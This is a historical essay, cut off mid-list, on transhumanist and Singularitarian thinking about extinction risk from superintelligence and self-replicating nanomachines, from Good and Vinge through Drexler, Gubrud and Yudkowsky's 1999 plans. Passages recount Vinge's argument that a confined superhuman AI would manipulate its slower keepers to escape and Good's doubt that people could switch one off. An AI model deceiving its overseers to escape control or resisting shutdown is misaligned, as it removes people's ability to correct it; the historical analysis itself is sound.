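# Transhumanist and Singularitarian views of existential risk from superintelligence and nanotechnology

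## Who the transhumanists and Singularitarians were

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and low intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but a movement under that name took shape only in the late 1980s, at first in California and then mainly on email lists. Its members hoped to become posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of present humans. A smaller group within the movement, the Singularitarians, cared most about the Singularity, by which they meant the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence or the rapid change they expected to follow it. They thought the Singularity desirable and worked to bring it about.

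The transhumanists and Singularitarians were technology enthusiasts who, in the 1990s, also spent a good deal of time thinking about how technology could cause human extinction. They believed that technology would abolish death and scarcity, and anything powerful enough to do that could also do terrible damage. They worried most about machines smarter than any human and self-replicating machines built on the scale of molecules.

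### The Extropians and their rivals in respectability

Through the 1970s and 1980s, people who wanted to live longer, freeze their bodies or settle space mostly belonged to separate groups. In 1988, Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and Tom Morrow gave them a shared magazine, *Extropy*, its title coined to mean the opposite of entropy. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. His own version, extropianism, had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order expressed the libertarian politics, and More later replaced it with "open society".

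The group's politics shaped how it thought about danger. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) described Californian futurists who wanted to "push ahead with every kind of technology as fast as possible" and to get rid of governments. People with these views were unlikely to ask regulators to ban dangerous machines.

In its first years, the Extropians mailing list admitted only paying members, who could not share posts with outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, joined later as a teenager and became the best-known Singularitarian. When a longtime member told him that nobody had archived the early posts, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of a great ancient library. The public archives start in 1996, so claims about who first had an idea on the list before then rely largely on memory.

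Yudkowsky (2000) called the list "a de facto major rendezvous point for futurists" while objecting to More's plan to vet newcomers. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the list, organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, inviting 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and everyone then debated the idea on the list for two weeks.

The same year, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted a group that was open to transhumanists of any political view and that universities might take seriously, since critics had found the earlier gatherings cultish. The association published a Transhumanist Declaration and a long list of frequently asked questions, which Bostrom drafted with comments from more than fifty people. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in over 100 countries.

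### Why cryonics, uploading, AI and nanotechnology went together

Transhumanists and Singularitarians used "molecular nanotechnology" to mean building products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. This has little to do with the coatings and powders that companies now sell as nanomaterials. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, set out the idea at book length in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His central concept is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would build structures to atomic precision by holding reactive molecules where they should bond. An assembler could also build another assembler, so their number could double repeatedly. This is the source of both the hope for very cheap manufacturing and the fear of machines that do not stop copying themselves. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that non-biological assemblers are impossible.

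The assembler was also relevant to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in 1962, reasoning that future medicine could repair both the freezing damage and the original cause of death, but he could not name a tool that would do this. Assemblers, which would be small enough to work inside a cell, were a concrete proposal for one.

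Uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, relied on the same hardware. Someone would have to scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run it as software. Molecular machines might do the scanning, and molecular manufacturing might supply a computer large enough to run the software. Such a computer could also run an artificial intelligence, which might design better molecular machines. People interested in one of these technologies therefore had reason to follow the others.

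A dislike of death underlay these views. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) counted 150,000 human deaths a day and hoped that his four grandparents, all still living, would survive until the Singularity. On this view, delaying the Singularity meant more deaths, and anyone who expected to be revived from cryonic preservation in a century had a personal stake in civilisation surviving until then.

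### An old fear and Good's argument

The worry that machines might displace people is older than any of these groups. Samuel Butler raised it in 1863, in *Darwin among the Machines*, and recommended giving up machine technology altogether. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one. The machines in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) do harm without malice, because their goal is badly specified. Ordered to guard people from harm, they interfere in everything and lobotomise those who resist.

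The argument that mattered most to the Singularitarians came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Transhumanists came to prefer the word superintelligence, for a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The reasoning is short:

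1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than people can.
3. Its designs would include still more intelligent machines, which could repeat the step.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is awkward because it makes control depend on the machine's cooperation.

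A critic said on television that nobody would bother to build a machine with human intelligence, because human reproduction is a cheaper way to produce brains. Good replied with a guess that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave little other support in the paper for the step from human-level to far greater intelligence, and much of the later dispute is about that step.

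Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good put the machine's value at perhaps a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because it might make the human race redundant. Good's warnings became more specific with time. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1959, and in 1970 proposed an association to study its consequences. By then Good doubted that people could switch off a superintelligence, because it would outwit them, and concluded that designers had to attend to its motives. Yudkowsky took up a similar problem thirty years later.

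### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge, who considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea, thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress speeding up.

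Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, as might large networks together with their users. People might be joined so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans.

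The essay also makes two arguments that recur throughout the later debate. The first is that nobody can prevent the Singularity, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only leaves that advantage to someone else. The second is that superhuman machines can't be safely confined. Drexler had suggested keeping them behind physical barriers or rules and examining their output. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also open the door. Rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour unrestricted machines.

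This second argument assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, a claim about motives that needs its own defence. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possible outcome and thought it might not be the most frightening, given how people treat animals. He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Progress would then level off, and people would live through a golden age that didn't lead to a Singularity.

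### Three meanings of one word

By 2007, "Singularity" was used for several incompatible ideas. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), originally the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools. Each had a modest core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace of the future | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
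| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind | Nobody can predict what such minds will do without being as smart as they are | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and reaches superintelligence very fast | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 is predicting how a world full of superhuman minds will behave, which is impossible according to the event horizon view. They are also assuming that progress will continue at its old pace once machines do the research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion view.

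Kurzweil, an American inventor, belongs to the first school and did more than anyone to popularize the word "Singularity", with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects the Singularity around 2045, a date he derives from long exponential trends in computing. The people who worried most about extinction were generally in the third school because, in its view, one machine could go from human level to superintelligence so quickly that nobody could correct its goals afterwards.

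Yudkowsky compared the loop to nuclear fission and said it would run away only if each improvement triggered, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the total from one improvement is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which approaches 10. If the average stays above 1, only physical limits cap the total. Good's argument gives a reason to expect some feedback, but it does not determine the average, and later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. Researchers are still working on the question. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through AI software, chip technology and chip production, and treats software as the loop that AI will probably automate first.

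AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes the term "singularity" as inconsistent and no longer much used among people who work on AI alignment. The term is still in use, though. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026) includes a story about what a good singularity might look like.

### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky later redefined it to mean someone who works to bring the Singularity about.

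The change is visible a year before the manifesto. In *LIST*, a message to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible" and would discuss practical matters such as business plans, funding and publicity. Applicants needed time, brains, influence or money, and because brains were in oversupply, Yudkowsky promised to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire". Although the group would soon be known for worrying about the values of machines, its charter excluded debate on whether a future is desirable in principle, along with most ethics and philosophy, and sent such questions back to the Extropians.

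Theory was more welcome on another list, SL4. Its name stands for "shock level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to grade how futuristic an idea a person can accept calmly. Level 0 is everyday technology. Nanotechnology, uploading and human-level AI are at level 3, and level 4 is the Singularity, with minds vastly beyond human ones. Many people used the scale to show off what fascinated them, but Yudkowsky (2000) protested that it measured what no longer shocked a person. He placed New Agers at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* recommended the scale to nanotechnology enthusiasts, a sign of how close the two circles were.

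SL4 was running by March 2000. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and said its moderators kept discussion on advanced subjects. According to SL4's chat page, SL4 was not affiliated with the Extropy Institute, but there was "considerable overlap" between the people in their chat rooms, which ran on the same machine.

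Yudkowsky published *The Singularitarian Principles* on January 1, 2000, and revised them in April 2001. They define a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, "and who works to that end". Yudkowsky explained that the "Singularity" in the word had once meant the idea but now meant the event. Four of the principles are part of the definition, while the rest only describe typical attitudes, any of which a Singularitarian could reject.

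The term *Singularity* concerns how a person imagines the event. Yudkowsky allowed for many views of it, from very fast economic growth to minds beyond comprehension, and thought they should lead to much the same practical work.

*Activism* requires the will to act. Yudkowsky gave a grade of 25 per cent for helping when a chance happens to arise, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them.

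*Ultratechnology* requires that the Singularity be a natural event with technological causes. A Singularitarian can have religious motives but must keep them out of the engineering. Under the manifesto's rough test, a result is technology if it comes from pressing a button and magic if it comes from chanting a spell.

*Globalism* requires a Singularity for the whole human race. Somebody who hoped to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind would not qualify as a Singularitarian, however hard they worked. The shared outcome does not have to be good. A Singularitarian could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity "and go on to better things", provided that they expected to die with everyone else.

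## Self-replicating machines as a threat to all life, 1986–1999

The first extinction scenario that transhumanists shared was about molecular machines. It came from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the same book that had given them hope of reviving people frozen after death. After ten chapters on what assemblers are and what good they might do, a chapter called "Engines of Destruction" describes the harm they could do to life on Earth.

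Writers had worried about machines that copy themselves long before this. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle list examples from every decade since the 1910s and quote a story in which automatic factories send out search teams for the last scraps of raw material. Drexler imagined such machines as small as bacteria and estimated how fast they would multiply.

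### How fast a replicator multiplies

Drexler estimated that the parts of a replicator, including a simple computer to direct it, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. If the machine placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying that a bacterium takes about as long under good conditions.

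Each copy of such a machine also makes copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours it has doubled 36 times, giving 2^36, or about 69 billion, machines. A single machine working alone would make only 36 copies in that time. Drexler added that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. These weights can be checked using the mass of one machine, which is roughly 2 × 10^-17 kilograms if its atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms.

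| Time elapsed | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7 × 10^19 | 1.5 tons |
| 38 hours 20 minutes | 138 | 3 × 10^41 | 7 × 10^24 kilograms, a little more than the Earth |

After ten hours, the machines together would still weigh less than a grain of rice, so people might not notice them until little time remained.

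Drexler pointed out that his replicator's bottle of chemicals would run dry long before the outcome in the last line, which he did not offer as a forecast. The doubling time stays at 1,000 seconds only if every machine always has the right elements within reach, and machines in the middle of a growing mass can reach only one another. The machines also need energy to break and form chemical bonds. Their energy demand and waste heat double with their number, and the heat would eventually destroy machines that could not get rid of it. In the final doubling before they outweighed the Earth, they would have to take in half its mass in under seventeen minutes. Freitas later quantified these limits.

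Drexler compared replicators with living things to argue, however, that they could end human life with far less than a planet's mass. Artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough "bacteria" that eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Real bacteria already find their own food and energy outdoors, so no law of nature rules out a machine that does the same. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. Drexler explained that the replicators need be neither gray nor gooey, and that the name was a reminder that whatever outcompetes life might be no more interesting than crabgrass.

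He also argued that devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would take a great deal of special hardware and rare isotopes, whereas a single speck of common elements might be enough to start a replicator plague.

### Accident, attack and oppression

Gray goo usually means an accident, and Drexler thought engineers could prevent accidents without much trouble. They could keep early replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. They could build in a counter that stops a machine after a fixed number of copies, or make the machine depend on a synthetic "vitamin" not found in nature. Evolution need not undo these precautions, because machines can carry spare copies of their instructions and repair any errors. Random changes make most computer programs fail, and Drexler expected the same of replicators unless someone designed them to evolve.

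Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit took the point further in their popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991). In its chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, they compared a replicator that escapes into the wild and survives there to a car that goes feral and refuels itself from tree sap. They argued that nobody builds a foraging car because it would be harder to design than an ordinary one, cost more and break down more often. Merkle, then at Xerox, made the same argument about factories. Bacteria must make all twenty amino acids themselves because they live in a hostile world, but a machine in a factory gets its parts delivered, and the ability to make them from scratch would waste time and energy. The book therefore proposed a design rule against building replicators that can use an abundant natural compound as fuel. It compared anyone who broke the rule and relied on a safety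 timer to a homeowner who wires the house with dynamite and trusts the catch on the trigger.

This is a good argument about industrial accidents, but it doesn't cover people who want a machine that lives in the wild. Drexler had already called theft and abuse the greater problem in 1986, because the engineer then faces intelligent opponents. The 1991 book calls abuse the chief danger. With molecular manufacturing, an army could go from a working prototype of a weapon to mass production in days, and it might also develop programmable "germs".

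The authors worried less about terrorists. They argued that nerve gas was easy to make and no terrorist had yet destroyed a city with it, so terrorists' use of a harder technology should not be a primary concern. Four years later, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people, which weakened this argument. The authors were themselves more pessimistic about the long run, expecting that if anyone could build anything, somebody would eventually release a dangerous replicator, perhaps out of spite.

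Drexler also warned of a government that stays in full control of its machines. Assemblers and AI could both destroy a country and police it, while nuclear weapons can only destroy it. Drexler thought an aggressive state could use the new machines to rule or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis". Rulers have so far needed their subjects as workers and soldiers. He wrote that a totalitarian state that no longer needed either might well discard most of its population.

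Drexler had AI in mind throughout. "Engines of Destruction" opens with replicating assemblers and thinking machines as a joint threat to people and to life on Earth, and warns that machines could surpass humans within decades. In his foreword to the book, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined intelligent machines made from trillions of molecular processors. Drexler also expected AI to speed up engineering. He considered automated design systems that work a million times faster than people, and thought the owner of such a system might gain an unbeatable lead in weapons or defences.

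### Why Drexler rejected bans and balance

Drexler's next chapter considers the obvious remedies and finds each inadequate. A country that suppresses the research leaves the lead to someone else, as Vinge would also argue. A worldwide treaty has a better chance in principle, but negotiators would not know where to draw the line, because ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, and ordinary computing leads to AI the same way. Inspectors could not check compliance as they can with reactors and missiles, because replicators are microscopic and software has no physical form. A power that tried to enforce a ban by war would have to conquer countries with nuclear weapons and then monitor the whole world forever.

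The 1991 book adds that a campaign for a ban would probably make matters worse. Governments would fear that others were continuing in secret and would fund secret programs of their own, so the campaigners would help cause the arms race they feared.

Drexler also considered a balance of power inadequate, though it had kept a measure of peace for four decades. During the Cold War, a country could lag several years behind in technology and still hold its own. With fast replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Even perfect equality might not help, because each side, like two frightened gunmen with their weapons drawn, could remove the threat by shooting first.

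Drexler wanted the democracies to keep their lead, stay as open as they safely could and invite the Soviet Union to take part. This would give them time to develop what he considered the only lasting solution, an active shield.

### How an active shield would work

An active shield is a defensive network of molecular machines that finds and destroys hostile replicators. Drexler's model was the immune system, and he called the shield "active" to distinguish it from a wall. The plan goes roughly as follows:

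1. The leading power builds the first assemblers and destroys the records of how it did so, to slow down imitators.
2. It gives everyone else limited assemblers, which make approved goods but cannot copy themselves freely.
3. It gives researchers sealed laboratories for unrestricted work. Each is the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair, and an incendiary charge destroys the contents if anything breaches the walls. Only information can get out.
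4. Inside these laboratories, engineers, hobbyists and automated design programs build both threats and defences and set them against each other until they have a defence that wins reliably.
5. The best designs go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space.
6. The leading power deploys the finished shield to protect people and the biosphere.

The contests in the fourth step had a precedent in EURISKO, an AI program by Douglas Lenat that had evolved winning fleets for a naval war game.

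Drexler admitted that the defence would start late. A dangerous replicator is much simpler than a system able to stop it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. The defenders also need assemblers to build the shield, and by the time they have assemblers, dangerous replicators are possible too. The shield also has to cope with everything an intelligent enemy could build, since an attacker needs only one design that works. The first three steps are meant to get the world through the period before the shield is ready.

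Drexler offered two reasons to expect a defensive shield to succeed. First, cells resist viruses, bodies resist bacteria and societies resist criminals, so defence against similar opponents is often possible, even after a billion years of competition. Second, defenders know the ground and have stockpiles and allies. Drexler conceded that biological and social defences often fail. The biological comparison is also limited because an immune system can fail in millions of individuals without ending the species, whereas a single failure of a shield covering the whole planet might be final.

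The second reason was political. Drexler thought an open-ended arms race between powers with assemblers would be hard to predict, but he expected the leading power to gain an overwhelming advantage first and use it to stop anyone from catching up. The shield would then face only what people could gather in secret. Much of his optimism therefore depends on one side dominating, and it is not clear how that side could secure its position while appearing unthreatening, as he wanted it to.

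The shield would be a worldwide population of armed molecular machines, and people would have to trust its design and its owners. A novelist who wrote for Nanotechnology Now (2004) called the idea "seemingly suicidal" but found it hard to think of an alternative. The Foresight Institute has continued to put forward the idea, more recently as "multipolar active shields" in *Defend Against Physical Threats*.

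### The Foresight Institute

Drexler and Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. Its first conference, on 27–29 October 1989, drew 150 people from three continents. The institute's own history, *1989*, lists participants from MIT, Caltech, IBM, Bell Labs and the University of Tokyo.

Much of the programme was laboratory science. A speaker from DuPont presented a protein designed from scratch, and another from IBM showed how to pin single molecules to a surface. Drexler outlined an assembler design, and Merkle spoke about controlling self-replicating systems. According to the Foresight Institute, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems asked what people could do with a trillion processors and admitted he had trouble imagining it. Joy later became one of nanotechnology's best-known critics.

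The institute brought together people with technical careers and people with transhumanist hopes, and some had both. Merkle, for example, also wrote about how molecular machines might repair the brains of cryonics patients. Its meetings could introduce extropians to laboratory progress and chemists to the idea that nanotechnology might end the world.

Simson Garfinkel (1990), an outsider, described in *Nanotechnology Critique* a "cult of Nanotechnology" that had grown out of a study group at MIT, with *Engines of Creation* as its manifesto. But members of this supposed cult disagreed on important matters, and one of the strongest attacks on Drexler's strategic assumptions came from a speaker at the institute's conference.

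### Gubrud on war between equals

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland accepted that assemblers might arrive within a few decades but doubted that any country would have them to itself for long. He expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed about five years away. Because starting early costs far more than starting slightly later, even a very large program would gain a lead of only a few years, and nuclear weapons would still deter the leader from exploiting that lead. Several powers would therefore acquire molecular manufacturing at about the same time, a situation whose outcome Drexler had found hard to predict.

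Gubrud was concerned with what happens when rivals can produce ordinary and extraordinary weapons in almost unlimited numbers. He had little interest in exotic weapons themselves. He thought a germ that kills people with certain DNA, for example, would endanger its makers and be useless against an enemy whose war machine runs without people.

Gubrud saw several ways nanotechnology could weaken the nuclear stalemate, which existed because nobody could expect to win a total war. Machines could dig deep shelters for an entire population, perhaps in days. Assemblers could build missile interceptors in almost any number, and insect-sized devices could enter an enemy's arsenal and disable it. A nuclear power that feared this might expand its arsenal to hundreds of thousands or even millions of warheads. Because radiation damages small machines, it might also build weapons that spread intense radioactivity,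 but those weapons would poison everything else as well.

Gubrud used two concepts from Cold War strategy to explain why the new confrontation would be unstable. One was the *arms race*, which is unstable if a country gains a significant advantage by building faster than its rival. If replicators double every fifteen minutes, a country that starts fifteen minutes late has half its rival's forces, and one that starts an hour late has a sixteenth. Gubrud thought a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed. In the most advanced case, a buildup might reach the limits of available matter and energy in about a day, so governments would have almost no time to negotiate. He acknowledged that early systems would be slower and need special facilities.

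A *crisis* is unstable if striking first gives an advantage in the fighting that follows. Gubrud pointed to the oceans and near-Earth space, where no border separates the two sides. Submarines had made the nuclear stalemate safer because they could hide, but a sea full of tiny sensors would leave them nowhere to hide. Opposing machines would mingle throughout the water, and one side could order all of its machines to strike at once. Warning of the attack could travel no faster than light, and in practice would travel more slowly. As the forces grow, opposing machines get closer together and need less time to strike, which makes striking first more valuable. Near-Earth space would be worse, because some weapons there might strike at the speed of light.

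Gubrud expected the transition to be the most dangerous period, and compared it with the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic bomb and the Cuban missile crisis. He thought economic upheaval would add to the danger. Countries that could make whatever they needed from local materials would trade less and lose a reason to keep the peace. They would also be able to exploit the seabed, Antarctica and space, where ownership is unsettled.

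His remedy was arms control and, ultimately, "an integrated international security system". He agreed with Drexler that inspectors could hardly verify a ban on assemblers in weapons production. But he thought countries could verify a promise not to build enormous arsenals, or the facilities to produce them, if they let one another monitor their territory. He wanted an early treaty against weapons in space, agreement on who owns the resources of the sea and space, and complete nuclear disarmament. Countries would keep their own laws, but a single global regime would replace their separate armed forces. He thought governments should start while they were at peace, because even a threat of force could make a weak agreement collapse.

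Gubrud's case for instability is more convincing than his remedy. He showed why rivals would be desperate to avoid falling behind, but the same fear would make them reluctant to give up their weapons first. He conceded that nuclear weapons might help deter a nanotechnology war, yet urged governments to abolish them. Bostrom later drew on the paper when he wrote about existential risk.

By March 2000, members of a mailing list on world systems were discussing a related paper, Thomas McCarthy's *Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System*. In a reply, the Institute for Global Futures Research objected that McCarthy wrote about what nanotechnology "will" do without overwhelming evidence, and that much of his reasoning depended on abundant new wealth. Gubrud's forecasts are open to a similar objection because, although he made his conclusion conditional on assemblers being feasible, he assumed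 that mature ones would be fast and cheap.

Part of Gubrud's argument doesn't depend on assemblers. In one of the earliest known uses of the term, he wrote of "artificial general intelligence", meaning systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can replace people in almost any industrial or military task. He thought people had always limited the pace of war production because they get tired, make mistakes and resist. An automated economy could build weapons without delay or protest, and could in effect reproduce itself, though more slowly than molecular machines. He wrote that the worst case might be for both technologies to arrive together, or for assemblers to arrive after the software for advanced AI already existed. If assemblers came early, the world might have time to get used to them.

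## The plan to build AI before nanotechnology arrived, 1996–2000

Yudkowsky thought Gubrud had written the only "halfway sane" analysis of nanotechnology and war. He accepted Gubrud's account of the danger but not the hope that governments could avert it through negotiation. He believed people would probably survive only if somebody built a smarter-than-human machine before anybody built weapons out of assemblers.

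Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about the Singularity since he was seventeen. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he finished the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996. By the end of 1998 he was in a hurry because he expected everyone to die if the Singularity came late.

### Why he wanted AI first

In December 1998, Billy Brown, a member of the Extropians list, asked why anyone should build a seed AI, a program that starts less intelligent than a human and repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds human ability. Yudkowsky replied, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." He expected gray goo within a few years of 2000. He would not try to slow nanotechnology research because he thought that would only take the technology from Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build the first assembler, and leave it to Saddam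 Hussein.

A month later, in *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody managed a "quick kill" in AI. He thought researchers at Zyvex or the Foresight Institute would naively publish their results and somebody else would use them to destroy the Earth. He suggested that Zyvex make its researchers work in threes and take truth tests, and ideally keep its equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. He expected the outcome to be decided by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

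Yudkowsky called Drexler's active shields "a pipe dream." He allowed that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but he expected them to fail against weapons every time. He did not think deterrence would work either, for the reasons Gubrud had given. He recalled somebody answering "That's not fair" when he pointed out, in an earlier debate about shields, that nobody had proposed one able to withstand nuclear bombs.

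In January he still named gray goo as one of the most probable ways for humanity to die. By August he said he was worried about deliberately developed weapons rather than goo. People on the list used the word "nanowar" for war fought with weapons made by or consisting of molecular machines.

Yudkowsky's best-known forecast dates from March 1999, in a thread titled *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". His most realistic dates were before 2015 for nanowar and 2020 for a seed AI, which put nanowar at least five years too early. At the earliest, he thought nanowar might come in 2003 and his own AI project, Elisson, might succeed by 2006. This was why he was not "picky" about which kind of Singularity he would accept.

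### The "current rate, no Singularity" dates

At the end of the year, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the argument into a programme in *The Plan to Singularity*. He wrote that "to win, we need to create an AI" and that to avoid losing, "we need to outrace nanotechnology". Winning meant that at least one mind beyond the human level existed and had enough power to prevent catastrophe. Losing meant any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System.

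An appendix dates each technology in "CRNS" time, which stands for "current rate, no Singularity". A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no other technology on the list arrived first.

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
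| Devices that join a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People whose brains were modified in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading available everywhere | 2060 |

Yudkowsky called these his best guesses and did not explain where most of them came from. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as expecting it in 2015. He turned this into a probability curve, with a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 and even odds by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments.

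Yudkowsky used the projected dates to set deadlines. At current rates, nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI, so AI development had to be sped up by at least ten years. He therefore set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and said that 2005 would be better. He considered this plausible because AI was comparatively easy to invest in and speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to accelerate. He also rejected enhancing human intelligence as too slow, because he thought any large improvement had to begin in infancy.

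A list member who posted as den Otter asked why uploading would take another twenty-five years when Yudkowsky had said that people would develop nearly everything in Drexler's books within a year of the first assembler. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, answered that the 2040 date for uploading assumed no nanotechnology, and offered a second timetable that started with the first assembler. He expected military "attack goo" after three months, before any means of defence or escape. Spaceships would follow after six months, a shield against accidental gray goo after a year, a lunar colony after two years and uploading after four.

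Den Otter had also looked up the paper by Merkle that Yudkowsky gave as his source for 2040, and could not find the date in it. Yudkowsky checked and agreed, though he still thought he remembered the estimate from somewhere. The paper was about a wiring diagram of the brain, which Yudkowsky did not think would be enough to run a mind.

### Choosing between two actions

Yudkowsky called his method "navigation". A navigator estimates how likely each possible future is under each action, multiplies each probability by the value of that future, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky illustrated the method with two imaginary actions, shown in the table below. The last column is calculated from his figures.

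| | Nanowar | Singularity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

The choice depends on how bad nanowar is compared with how good the Singularity is. Suppose the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth −L and everything else is worth 0. Action 1 is then worth 0.5 − 0.3L and action 2 is worth 0.45 − 0.2L, so action 2 is better if L is greater than 0.5. Anyone who thinks nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good should choose action 2, which lowers the chance of the Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of nanowar by ten.

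Setting "neither" at zero undervalues action 2, though. Yudkowsky believed that if intelligence survived in the Solar System, somebody would eventually build an AI, so a future with neither event still has a good chance of a Singularity later. If such a future is worth v and nanowar is counted as only zero, action 2 still wins as long as v is greater than one third.

So the arithmetic favours caution, and Yudkowsky's first rule of navigation was not to lose permanently. He still recommended haste because he believed that waiting would lead to nanowar and that only an AI could prevent it. Someone who used the same reasoning method but thought a hastily built AI was a likely cause of extinction could decide to wait. Bostrom later made a more guarded case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology.

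Yudkowsky said he had never done the arithmetic, because rough quantities were enough to give clear advice. If small changes in the estimates would reverse the advice, he thought people should decide some other way. He applied the reasoning to quarrels among transhumanists, some of whom preferred uploading to AI because they trusted minds that had started out human. He argued that even if they were right, they should not sabotage AI projects, because the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

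### From a programming tool to a seed AI

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. He wanted an entire industry to do most of the work, as had happened with the World Wide Web. His model for the software was Lenat's EURISKO, which he considered the only serious attempt at an artificial mind so far. The plan was roughly this:

1. A small team designs a programming language called Flare and a general framework for AI programs called Aicore, and releases both as open-source software that anyone can use and improve.
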